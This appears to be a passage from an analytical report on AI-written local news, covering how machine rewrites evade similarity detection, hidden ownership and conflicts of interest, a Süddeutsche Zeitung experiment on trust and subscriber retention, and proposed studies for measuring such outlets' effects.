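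AI makes such copying much harder to see. The researchers had three language models each rewrite 200 articles, and their software for detecting similar text failed to match a single rewritten version to its original. A reader who compares two versions of the same article might reasonably think two journalists had looked into the story. Anyone who measures the variety of news by comparing wording could likewise mistakenly conclude that AI had made the news more diverse.

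Ownership can be equally hard to see. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Dupré, 2026) compiled a list of the company's sites because they ranged from established news titles to hobby blogs with no obvious connection. Daily News is open about its network, but its 45 titles share one company's data and software. The software also scores each published article on newsworthiness, sourcing and political leaning. If Allen reaches thousands of towns, a change to how the software scores newsworthiness could affect all of them at once, even if each has its own editor.

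Cheap software also lets more people start outlets, which should work against concentration. But some of the new owners have a stake in what they cover. *Former Seattle City Council president launches AI-powered site* (Bishop, 2026) describes CivicTide, where former council president Sara Nelson tracks the council's legislation and publishes opinion pieces about it. Justin Evans, founder of South Shore News, sits on the governing board of Whitman, Massachusetts. Both know local government well, and residents may be better off with their coverage than with none. But if Whitman has no other news source, its residents depend on a board member to report the board's mistakes.

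### The experiment at Süddeutsche Zeitung

If machine-made material makes people distrust all news, it could hurt honest publishers too. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested this with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. The newspaper randomly assigned some readers to see how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones.

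The demonstration raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 SD and lowered trust in news by 0.1 SD, including trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. Yet these readers' daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5% immediately afterward, and subscriber retention was 1.1% higher after five months.

The effect on retention is proportionally large because few subscribers would have left anyway. Campante and colleagues estimate that departures fell by about a third, which implies that about 21 of every 1,000 subscribers left in that time instead of roughly 32. Their explanation is that when fakes become more common, people trust all news less, but a source that can still tell true from false becomes more valuable relative to the alternatives.

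The fall in trust gives critics some support, but the experiment shows that losing trust does not necessarily make readers give up on good journalism. It also offers little support to operators of automated outlets, because the newspaper that gained had human journalists and a long-standing reputation, and it gained because readers became more worried about AI. A new outlet might suffer the same loss of trust without an established reputation to offset it, whether people or software wrote its stories.

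The experiment also used images and existing readers of a national newspaper, and it warned those readers through a deliberate demonstration. Most readers of machine-written local news get no such warning. The extra visits also do not show that readers learned more, and some of the extra attention may have come at the expense of other newspapers.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

The most useful test would compare towns that have a Daily News edition with towns still waiting for one. Daily News can't open everywhere at once, so it could choose at random which of its applicants' towns get an edition first. Researchers could then ask residents of all the towns simple questions about recent local decisions, such as whether the council had raised the water rates. With 200 towns and 50 residents surveyed in each, they could detect a rise in correct answers from 30% to about 34%, assuming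 that knowledge is only weakly correlated among residents of the same town (an intraclass correlation of 0.03).

Researchers would need to analyze towns with and without an existing newspaper separately, and count the existing papers' reporters and subscribers before and after the automated edition launches. A rise in residents' knowledge in towns without a newspaper would support the operators. If the automated edition led the newspaper in a place like Ouray to cut its only reporter, the critics would have good evidence for their main fear.

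People could measure accuracy by checking a random sample of articles against recordings of the meetings. They should also list each meeting's most important decisions before reading the coverage, then count how many the outlet reported. Otherwise, an outlet could get a perfect score by reporting pet adoptions accurately and leaving out a new data center. Testing for uniformity would mean tracing stories to their original sources, since comparing the text no longer works. A measure of concentration should count owners and include chatbots, as *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) does for 77 countries and seven AI systems.

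Accountability is harder to measure because much of a reporter's influence comes from what officials avoid doing when they expect questions. Researchers could count how often an outlet reveals something officials had not made public, and how often a council reopens a decision afterward. They could also compare how many candidates run for local office. An automated edition might do well on the knowledge questions and still miss a private agreement between the mayor and the data center company, because nobody would mention it in a public meeting.
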